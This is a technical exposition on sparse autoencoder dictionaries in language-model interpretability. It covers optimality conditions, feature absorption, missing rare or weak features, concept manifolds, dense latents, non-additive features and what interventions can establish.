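Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead asks which dictionaries can be optima of the training objective. The objective is the original SAE loss with the penalty weight written as 2λ, minimised over non-negative codes, unit-length atoms and the offset c. If a small change to a dictionary and its codes lowers this loss, training has not reached an optimum. The analysis assumes nothing about how the data arose, and it idealises the encoder by giving each input the code that minimises the loss.

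Suppose a dictionary contains an atom d₁ for "dog" and another, d₂, for "labrador", with strengths z₁ and z₂. For any small ε,

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ − εz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ + εd₁).

The right-hand side uses less of "dog" and tilts the labrador atom towards it, without changing the reconstruction. Rescaling the tilted atom to unit length raises z₂ by a factor of about 1 + ε·d₁ᵀd₂. The total strength therefore falls by about ε(1 − d₁ᵀd₂)z₂, unless the two atoms are identical.

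This change is allowed only if z₁ − εz₂ never becomes negative. Every labrador is a dog, so z₁ is positive whenever z₂ is, and a small enough ε always keeps the difference from becoming negative. A dictionary with both features is therefore never optimal, whatever the angle between them.

If the second feature sometimes fires without the first, the change would require a negative strength. The only way to keep the reconstruction exact is to raise z₁ on every input and cancel the increase with the offset. This costs more than it saves if

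max of z₂ while z₁ = 0 ≥ (1 − d₁ᵀd₂) · mean of z₂.

Dorrell's full condition covers all features together. For every feature i,

(1 − d_iᵀd_j) for all j ∈ convex hull of {z_j / mean(z_j) for all j, on inputs where z_i = 0}.

The left-hand side is a list with one number for each feature j. On the right, each input where feature i is off gives a list of the same length, and the *convex hull* contains every weighted average of these lists. The condition means that while one feature is off, the others must vary enough, and in enough combinations, that the change above brings no improvement.

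Dictionaries can satisfy this condition by splitting or absorption. In splitting, an SAE drops "dog" and learns an atom for each breed. In absorption, it keeps the "dog" atom, but the atom fires only for breeds without their own atom. Either way, the atoms no longer fire together, and "labrador" reaches its full strength while the other atoms are off. If a general feature is missing from a dictionary, that is therefore no evidence that the network lacks it, because this objective would remove it even if the network had it.

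### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

A second condition concerns the residual r. Take any pattern s of numbers over the inputs that averages to zero. Then, for every feature i,

λ · min(s) ≤ −mean(d_iᵀr · s) ≤ λ · max(s),

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which feature i is off. The middle term measures how much the reconstruction would improve or worsen if feature i took on a little of the pattern s. The two limits reflect the extra penalty for keeping all strengths non-negative.

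For a missing feature, let s be its strength minus its average. If the missing feature varies widely while each learned feature is off, the limits are far apart and the missing feature can stay in the residual. But if "labrador" is missing and "dog" is in the dictionary, s has the same value on every input where "dog" is off. The two limits are then equal, and the condition can hold only if the residual takes exactly the right value. An optimal dictionary meets the condition by mixing some of the labrador direction into the "dog" atom, even if the true directions are perpendicular. Searching the residual for "labrador" may therefore find little of it.

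Dorrell's third result is a test of whether another atom would help. Adding an unused atom cannot lower the loss if every residual satisfies

‖r‖ ≤ λ.

If the new atom points along the residual r of one input and has a small strength a, the squared error falls by 2a‖r‖ − a² and the penalty rises by 2λa. The atom therefore lowers the total only if ‖r‖ is greater than λ. A dictionary that is locally optimal and passes this test is also globally optimal.

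Failing this test does not show that a true feature is missing, because with enough atoms the objective favours a separate atom for each direction from the offset to an activation, however few features generated the data. Trained SAEs are also far from passing. For the GPT-2 SAE that Dorrell studied, λ is about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean, so passing would require leaving less than 0.1% of the variance unexplained. This SAE leaves 14% unexplained.

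### Results on a trained SAE

Dorrell checked the other two conditions on that SAE, which has 24,576 atoms and was trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with web text. On 65,024 tokens of similar text, about 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition between features. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and again none violated it. Dorrell also tested sets of up to 100 features around the 25 that came closest to failing, and none failed.

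Applying the same SAE to other layers did produce violations. In the table, the residual ratio is the smallest λ that would satisfy the second condition, divided by the λ used in training. A ratio above 1 is a violation.

| Layer | Variance unexplained | Violating pairs | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 | 0.63 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 | at most 0.35 |
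| 9 | 25% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 | 17 |

On layer 8 with other text, the SAE had no violating pairs on English Wikipedia but had some on French, German and code. One atom responded to French words inside English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that a second atom, for words like "as", never fired without it. The two had fired separately in the web text. The residual condition failed only on code, where the ratios were 1.0 to 1.9, and at layer 10.

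The conditions can thus detect that an SAE no longer fits its data, but they are rather insensitive. At layer 4, the residual condition still held although the SAE left 77% of the variance unexplained. At layers 7 and 9, the unexplained variance had roughly doubled, but there were no violating pairs. The violations are more useful for showing which atoms have changed their meaning.

The 14 million passes are weak evidence about missing features. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens with strength 1 has a mean of 0.01. It passes the test against a perpendicular feature if it reaches a strength of 0.01 on just one token where the other feature is off. A pair can fail only if one feature is nested almost perfectly within the other. Absorption removes nesting, so an SAE full of absorbed features could pass on every pair. Even with the lower cutoff, the test left out about 64% of the atoms because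 they fired too rarely.

The conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. An optimum may also differ from the true dictionary, and it always does when the features form a hierarchy.

### Checking for known concepts

Labels allow a more direct test for missing features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". They labelled each sentence with the correct name, the repeated name and the order in which the two names first appear.

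From these labels they built a *supervised dictionary*. Its atom for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. A sentence's activation should then be close to the overall average plus one such atom for each of its three labels.

This supervised dictionary can show that a concept is present in the activations before we check whether an SAE has found it. If a linear method cannot detect the concept there, the concept's atom shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Makelov and colleagues also swapped atoms, such as Mary's for another name's, and checked that the model's answer changed as it should. If a supervised atom does not shrink to zero and passes the swap test, but no SAE atom matches it, the SAE has probably missed something that the network uses.

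Such a case occurred in one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The head's input represented both names, and removing either changed the model's preference for the correct name by a similar amount. SAEs trained on these activations with many different settings had, at best, matching atoms for 85% of the correct names but only 10% of the repeated ones.

The supervised atoms for the correct names were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the longer atoms from the activations, new SAEs found more features for the repeated names. Strong features can apparently keep an SAE from learning weaker ones in the same activation, even when both matter to the network.

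A concept with no matching atom may still be spread across several atoms. In the same experiments, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more atoms with no clear meaning. Training a classifier on all the codes together would test for this.

The main limitation is that someone has to think of the concept first. In this task, earlier researchers had worked out which attributes the model uses. A researcher who worries about deception can collect labelled examples and look for a matching atom, but the test can't determine whether concepts that nobody thought to check are missing.

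### Rare features

A feature that fires once per million tokens appears about 500 times in 500 million tokens, the number Korznikov and colleagues used to train their SAEs. With batches of 4,096 tokens, only about one batch in 240 would contain it.

The feature also has little effect on the loss. If it makes up 10% of an activation's energy when it fires, leaving it out adds only one ten-millionth of the total energy to the error. An atom that removes 0.1% of the energy on 1% of tokens reduces the error a hundred times as much, so an SAE with a limited number of atoms lowers its loss more by refining a common feature. Engels and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that SAEs do learn more common features first. How often an element, city, animal or food occurred in the data predicted whether an SAE had an atom for it.

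Tests usually cover even less text than training does. Dorrell's 65,024 tokens have a 6% chance of containing such a feature, and the 247,000 activations Engels and colleagues used have a 22% chance. A random sample needs about 3 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including it. Collecting text about the concept is far more efficient, but this again works only for concepts someone has thought of.

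### What the same data cannot reveal

More data or a larger dictionary can expose a rare or weak feature, though a feature below the noise threshold remains hard to detect on a single input. Some missing features leave no evidence in the activations, so neither approach can expose them.

If a feature never fires in the data, neither the residual nor any number of retrained SAEs can reveal it. A test on ordinary text therefore provides no evidence about features that respond only to unusual inputs.

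The data also cannot separate two features that always fire together in the same proportion. Text in which only one of them fires would separate them, if such text exists.

Absorption can create the same problem. Suppose the features "dog" and "labrador", with directions d₁ and d₂, always have strength 1 when present, so the activation is d₁ for other dogs and d₁ + d₂ for labradors. A dictionary with "dog" and "labrador" fits these data exactly, but so does one with separate entries for "labradors" and "other dogs". If the two strengths varied independently, labrador activations would spread out over a plane, and the data would at least show that they have two parts. When the strengths are fixed, the data don't show this, and new text can't help because every labrador is a dog. The researcher would have to change the activation along d₁ or d₂ and see how the network responds.

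## When activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions

Every guarantee discussed so far assumes that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions plus small noise. Recovery theory tolerates one departure from this, in which many weak features accompany a few strong ones. It does not cover features that trace out curves, features that are active on a large share of inputs, or features whose effects depend on one another. Some evidence suggests that language models have all three kinds of feature.

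### Codes that are only approximately sparse

Let z_k be the code that keeps the k largest strengths in z and sets the rest to zero. In their 2005 paper, Candes and colleagues proved that basis pursuit with tolerance η returns a code ẑ that satisfies

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ C₁·η + C₂·‖z − z_k‖₁/√k

if the noise has length at most η and the dictionary's restricted isometry constants satisfy δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2. With δ_4k = 0.2, C₁ is about 12 and C₂ about 8.8. The first term is the error due to noise, and the second is the total strength of the neglected features divided by √k.

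To see why, let h = ẑ − z. Both codes reproduce x to within η, so ‖Dh‖ ≤ 2η. Basis pursuit picks the code with the smallest total strength, so ‖ẑ‖₁ ≤ ‖z‖₁. It follows that the total strength of h outside the k strongest positions of z is at most its total strength inside them plus twice the neglected strength. So h is nearly sparse, and restricted isometry prevents a nearly sparse h from being long when Dh is short.

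The second term grows quickly when there are many weak features. Suppose 40 features have strength 1 and another 400 have strength 0.05. The weak ones hold only about 2% of the code's energy, but their strengths add up to 20, so the bound allows an error of 28. The code has a length of 6.4, so returning all zeros would give an error of 6.4, which is well below the bound.

The typical case is much milder. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, studied a code with a small random strength added to every entry. If those strengths have variance σ₀² and the atoms are spread evenly, the activation behaves as if the code were exactly sparse and the noise variance had risen from σ² to

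σ² + (n/d)·σ₀².

The coherence and restricted isometry constants hardly change. In the example, if d = 768, n = 4,096 and the weak features point in random directions, they add noise of about 0.036 per entry. The 4.1σ threshold from the stopping rules is then about 0.15. The strong features are far above this threshold, but the weak ones are not recovered.

Superposition introduces the factor n/d, which raises the strength a feature needs to stand out. For the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 32 atoms per dimension, a feature would have to be about 27 times as strong as the typical background strength σ₀. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) notes that a tail of real but weak features is even worse than random noise. With fewer dimensions, fewer features are recoverable, so more of them join the tail. The same paper cites a result that exact support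 recovery with this kind of background noise requires d to grow in proportion to n rather than to log n.

So an explanation can be right about the strong features even when many weak ones are present. It can show that a feature isn't strong, but not that it is absent.

### Features that lie on curves and surfaces

A weak feature still has a fixed direction, but the values of some concepts lie along a smooth curve or surface, called a *manifold*. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found days of the week arranged in a circle, years along a helix and colours on a curved surface in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation step by step between the average activations for neighbouring temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

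A circle technically fits x = Dz. A day at angle θ is cos θ times one direction plus sin θ times another, so two fixed directions are enough if strengths can be negative. But neither strength means anything alone, and any other pair of axes in the plane would work equally well. The identifiability proofs don't help choose a pair, because they can't separate two atoms that are always active together.

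Bhalla and colleagues therefore ask whether an SAE finds the right subspace. Let k be the number of dimensions that the manifold spans, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. Their theorem assumes that some k atoms span exactly that subspace and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

This is the coherence condition for OMP and basis pursuit, except that k is now the number of dimensions of one manifold. If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with error at most λ, then OMP on its dictionary represents the whole manifold using those k atoms, with error proportional to λ. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*.

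The theorem applies to a manifold that is active alone, and for a circle it requires only μ < 1/3. If 20 circles are active at once, they span 40 dimensions and the same argument requires μ < 1/79. No dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions can satisfy that condition.

SAE codes are also non-negative, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them. Covering the whole circle requires a third atom in the plane, but then two of the three have an absolute inner product of at least 0.5, which breaks the condition. The SAE could instead use its offset to shift the circle into the wedge, but both atoms would then have to be active even on inputs unrelated to days.

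SAEs can represent a manifold in two other ways. In *shattering*, different atoms cover different stretches of the curve and rarely fire together. In *dilution*, many overlapping atoms fire at each point and no small group accounts for the whole. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that reconstructing each manifold took far more atoms than the manifold has dimensions, which is the sign of dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that encoded the decade.

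The training loss encourages this because every additional atom lowers it, even though there is only one concept. On a circle of radius 1, if one atom fires at each point, 4 evenly spaced atoms leave 18% of the energy unexplained, 8 leave 5% and 24 leave 0.6%. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an SAE may keep adding atoms to a manifold instead of using them for rarer features.

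Curves could also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose suggested that SAEs with different random starts may find different ways to approximate a nonlinear feature with directions. Bhalla and colleagues found weak agreement between the atoms of different SAEs but strong agreement between their codes for points on a given manifold, because the SAEs had preserved the same shape but divided it differently.

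### Features that are active on many inputs

Some SAE atoms fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. If a hundred features were each active on 30% of tokens, an average token would have 30 of them active. That is a sizeable part of the total for Gemma-2-2B, which the rule of thumb limits to fewer than 200 active features per token.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these dense atoms are an artefact of training. They took Gemma-2-2B's activations, removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense atoms, but removing the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary atoms did not have this effect. The dense signal is therefore in the activations, though this doesn't show that each dense atom is a separate feature.

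Most of the densest atoms come in nearly opposite pairs. An SAE with non-negative strengths needs such a pair to represent one variable that can be positive or negative. A dictionary with such pairs has coherence close to 1, so it fails every test based on coherence. This is harmless if the two atoms in a pair never fire together, but an explanation should then report one signed variable instead of two features.

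The meaning of other dense atoms seems to change from text to text. One pair of opposite atoms seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along several such pairs and had a language model judge which atom's examples each continuation resembled. The judgement was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions may track the current topic, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to interpret. If they are right, no single label for such an atom would be correct.

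### Strengths that interact

*PolySAE* (2026) questions whether atoms' contributions simply add up. For example, "coffee" and "star" together may need a direction for "Starbucks" that neither atom contains. PolySAE adds terms for such interactions to the decoder.

An ordinary SAE could give "Starbucks" its own atom, so interactions of this kind don't rule out a sparse sum. But 4,096 features have 8.4 million pairs, and an atom for a pair would fire only when both features in the pair do, which is the nesting that leads to absorption.

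Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested additivity with adjectives. If features simply add up, "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". SAEs that were wide enough behaved this way on synthetic data built from known directions. They then put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns and recorded which SAE features were active on the noun itself. Features of the bare noun stopped being active when adjectives were added, and the changes in the active set did not match human judgements of how much the concept had changed.

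They take this as evidence that SAE features do not combine additively in real text. It is weaker evidence about the activations, because the encoder could produce the same result if a new feature interferes with the readout of an old one and pushes it below its threshold. TopK SAEs can't pass the test, since every gained feature displaces another. A more direct test would check whether adding "yellow" shifts the activations by the same vector for every noun.

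### What each SAE design assumes about geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an encoder's design determines what shape the set of activations on which an atom fires can take. A concept with a different shape can't have an atom to itself.

| Design | When an atom fires | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | The activation is on one side of a plane | A plane can separate each concept from all the others |
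| TopK | Its score is among the k largest | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of atoms |
| SpaDE | The activation is close to the atom's reference point | Concepts are separated by distance |

The first assumption fails when different magnitudes along the same direction represent different concepts. Suppose strength 1 means "warm" and strength 3 means "hot". A ReLU atom that fires at 1 but not at 3 must also fire at 0, where neither concept applies. In a two-dimensional test, the best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms achieved an F1 score of 1 on an easily separable concept (F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses). Their scores never exceeded 0.5 on a concept that no straight line could separate.

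The TopK assumption fails when concepts differ in dimension. Hindupur and colleagues built five clusters whose dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more atoms for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle both cases, and it scored 1 on both concepts in the two-dimensional test. But these experiments used concepts that exclude one another, so no activation was a sum of several concepts. Bhalla and colleagues prove that distance-based designs have trouble with sums. If an activation contains both a day and a colour, a nearby reference point has to represent that particular combination. Seven days and ten colours therefore need 70 reference points, while an additive dictionary needs 17 atoms. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained only about 62%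 of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the five standard designs.

The matching-pursuit SAE relaxes the ReLU assumption differently. *From Flat to Hierarchical* explains that the SAE's later steps read from the residual, so it can find features that no single linear readout of the activation can detect. A feature that appears under one design but not another may reflect the design's assumption, so it is useful to compare designs as well as retrain the same one.

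### Sparse features and the variables a network uses

Even a sparse sum that reproduces the activations exactly may be the wrong description of the computation. For example, the early layers of a network that draws animals might turn each request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the later layers might draw from those numbers alone. If all fifty matter for every animal, the variables the network uses are not sparse.

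Suppose we train an SAE on these fifty numbers, using requests for thousands of animals. If every giraffe has the same settings, one "giraffe" atom reconstructs all of them. With one atom per animal, each activation has one active feature, and the SAE reconstructs it exactly. This is the easy case of dictionary learning, k = 1, so every condition for recovery holds, and retraining could return the same atoms each time. Yet the later layers contain no unit for giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to values that describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, although the dictionary has no unicorn atom.

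In this example, the SAE has recovered a *sparse generator*, a pattern from which one can build the activations, but not the variables the network computes with.

Apollo Research gives two more examples. A network might divide a curve into 100 directions, with the finest divisions where later layers need them, while an SAE divides the same curve into 500. Ten neurons might approximate x², so that later layers read only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. Nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others, so identifying it requires looking at the weights that read it.

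This problem may not apply to language models. Unlike the animal network, a language model performs a huge number of tasks, and any one input involves only a few. The variables for drawing animals would then be active together on rare inputs and inactive on the rest, so they would be sparse. An SAE with a limited number of atoms might also learn 50 atoms for the shared variables rather than thousands for individual animals.

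The second part of this reply weakens as dictionaries grow, because a larger dictionary has room for the individual animals. The meta-SAE split an "Einstein" atom into parts, which suggests that large SAEs do learn such combinations. Apollo Research points out that activations can have a compositional structure that the model ignores, but accepts that its argument isn't conclusive.

### What interventions can settle

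The usual reply is that interventions can show whether the network uses a feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) cites evidence that SAE features causally affect behaviour and takes this as a sign that they capture real computational structure.

Such tests can count against a feature. If removing it has no effect on a wide range of relevant inputs, there is little reason to think the network relies on it there. A positive result shows that later layers respond to something along that direction, but not that the atom is the unit they respond to. For example, adding the "giraffe" atom would make the animal network draw a giraffe, because it sets the size, furriness and tail length all at once. Partly random SAEs also did as well as trained ones on causal editing in the tests on Gemma-2-2B.

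An edit can also succeed for a superficial reason. Ma and colleagues note that an atom that detects the word "wait" may separate reasoning from other text, and that strengthening it may make the model write "wait" more often. This would change the style of the output even though the atom doesn't represent reasoning.

Increasing tail length alone is a more informative intervention because it can distinguish the competing accounts. If the network uses tail length as a variable, the result should be the same animal with a longer tail, even in combinations that never occurred in the data. We have no reason to expect such a clean change if the network treats "giraffe" as a unit. But to run this test, someone must first propose tail length as a variable and find its direction, and an SAE with only animal atoms doesn't provide either.

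By this standard, the steering results for manifolds are suggestive but not decisive, because moving an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" would probably shift the probabilities gradually even if the network had seven separate day features. Sun and colleagues went further with one pair of dense atoms. Removing the pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning they became more certain. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations to a standard size, as one would expect if the network uses the pair's direction to control its confidence through that step.

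### Signs that the assumption fails

Co-activation can reveal atoms that share a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues set s_i to 1 when atom i fires and −1 when it doesn't, then fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j + Σ h_i·s_i).

The h_i account for how often each atom fires, and J_ij measures the direct link between two atoms after controlling for the other atoms. Captured manifolds give mostly positive links, shattered ones give strongly negative links, and diluted ones give a mixture. On three known manifolds, these links grouped the right atoms, while cosine similarity between atoms did not. The method also found a previously unknown group of atoms related to measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Ordinary mutually exclusive categories would also produce negative links, so a researcher still has to check whether the group forms a curve.

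The table lists this and other signs, with a claim that remains defensible if they appear.

| Sign | Another possible cause | Defensible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths tail off without a gap | The weak entries are noise | The strongest features are present; nothing follows about weak ones |
| Atoms differ between runs, but span the same subspace | Several true features share that subspace | The activation has this component in the subspace |
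| Related atoms take turns along a scale | Separate categories that exclude one another | The activation is near this value on the scale |
| Two nearly opposite atoms, at least one of them dense | Two features that happen to oppose each other | One signed variable has this value |
| Adding a property removes features | Absorption or encoder error | The list describes this input but is not an inventory of its properties |

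To help rule out the SAE itself as the cause, a researcher can repeat the checks on an SAE trained on activations constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions from a planted dictionary. If the same signs appear just as often, training or the encoder can produce them even when the assumption holds. If they are much more common in the real activations, a failure of the assumption is the more likely cause.

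If the day atoms form a circle, an explanation should say "this activation lies near Wednesday on a circle of days" and report the reconstruction error for that group of atoms. Saying "the Wednesday feature is active at 2.1" would imply a separate unit with its own strength. Interventions are needed to test whether the network computes with the circle, with seven separate days or with something else.
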